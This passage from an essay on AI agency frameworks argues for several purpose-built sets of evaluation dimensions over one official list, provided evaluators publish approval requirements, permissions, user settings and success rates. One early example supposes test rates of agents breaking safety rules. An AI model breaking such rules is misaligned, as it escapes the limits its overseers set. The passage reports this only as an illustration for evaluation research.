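Lassiter and Bent argue for shared criteria, partly so that researchers can compare results. Suppose one team finds that agents break a safety rule in 5 per cent of tests and another finds 20 per cent. If both teams had described their agents on the same dimensions, a reader could at least check whether the second team's agents had more autonomy or longer tasks.

They also argue that unclear definitions affect users. They cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how far it might go, a problem the researchers call "prompt gambling". The problem is real, but a common set of dimensions might not help much. Those users needed to know what one product would do without asking them first, and a clear notice could explain that.

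The strongest reason to keep several sets is that some of their disagreements can't be resolved by compromise. A single goal dimension can't give higher scores both for having a clear objective and for having several competing ones. A single autonomy score also can't describe the email assistant both as its owner uses it and as it would be with different settings. A common set could include all of these separately, but the longer profiles would leave more systems incomparable.

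Merging lists also creates overlaps. For example, the six dimensions in *Simply explained*, a guide by the consultancy EY, correspond to OpenAI's four components plus generality and impact. EY says that a system highly developed on all six is "more agentic and therefore more impactful", which is partly true by definition because impact is one of the six.

A common set would also need someone to maintain it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds no established procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks even for Levels of AGI, which is public and has gone through several versions. Those decisions remain tied to the company that wrote the framework, which also builds models that others may want to rate with it.

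Several sets of dimensions, each suited to its purpose, therefore seem better than one official list, as long as evaluators publish the facts behind their scores. These include which actions need approval, what tools and permissions the system has, which settings a user can change, and how often it succeeds at which tasks. A researcher could use these facts to compare experiments, and a regulator could use them to score the same system under a different scheme without starting again. Getting the facts may be harder than agreeing on a list, since developers' public documents left many gaps in Staufer and colleagues' index.
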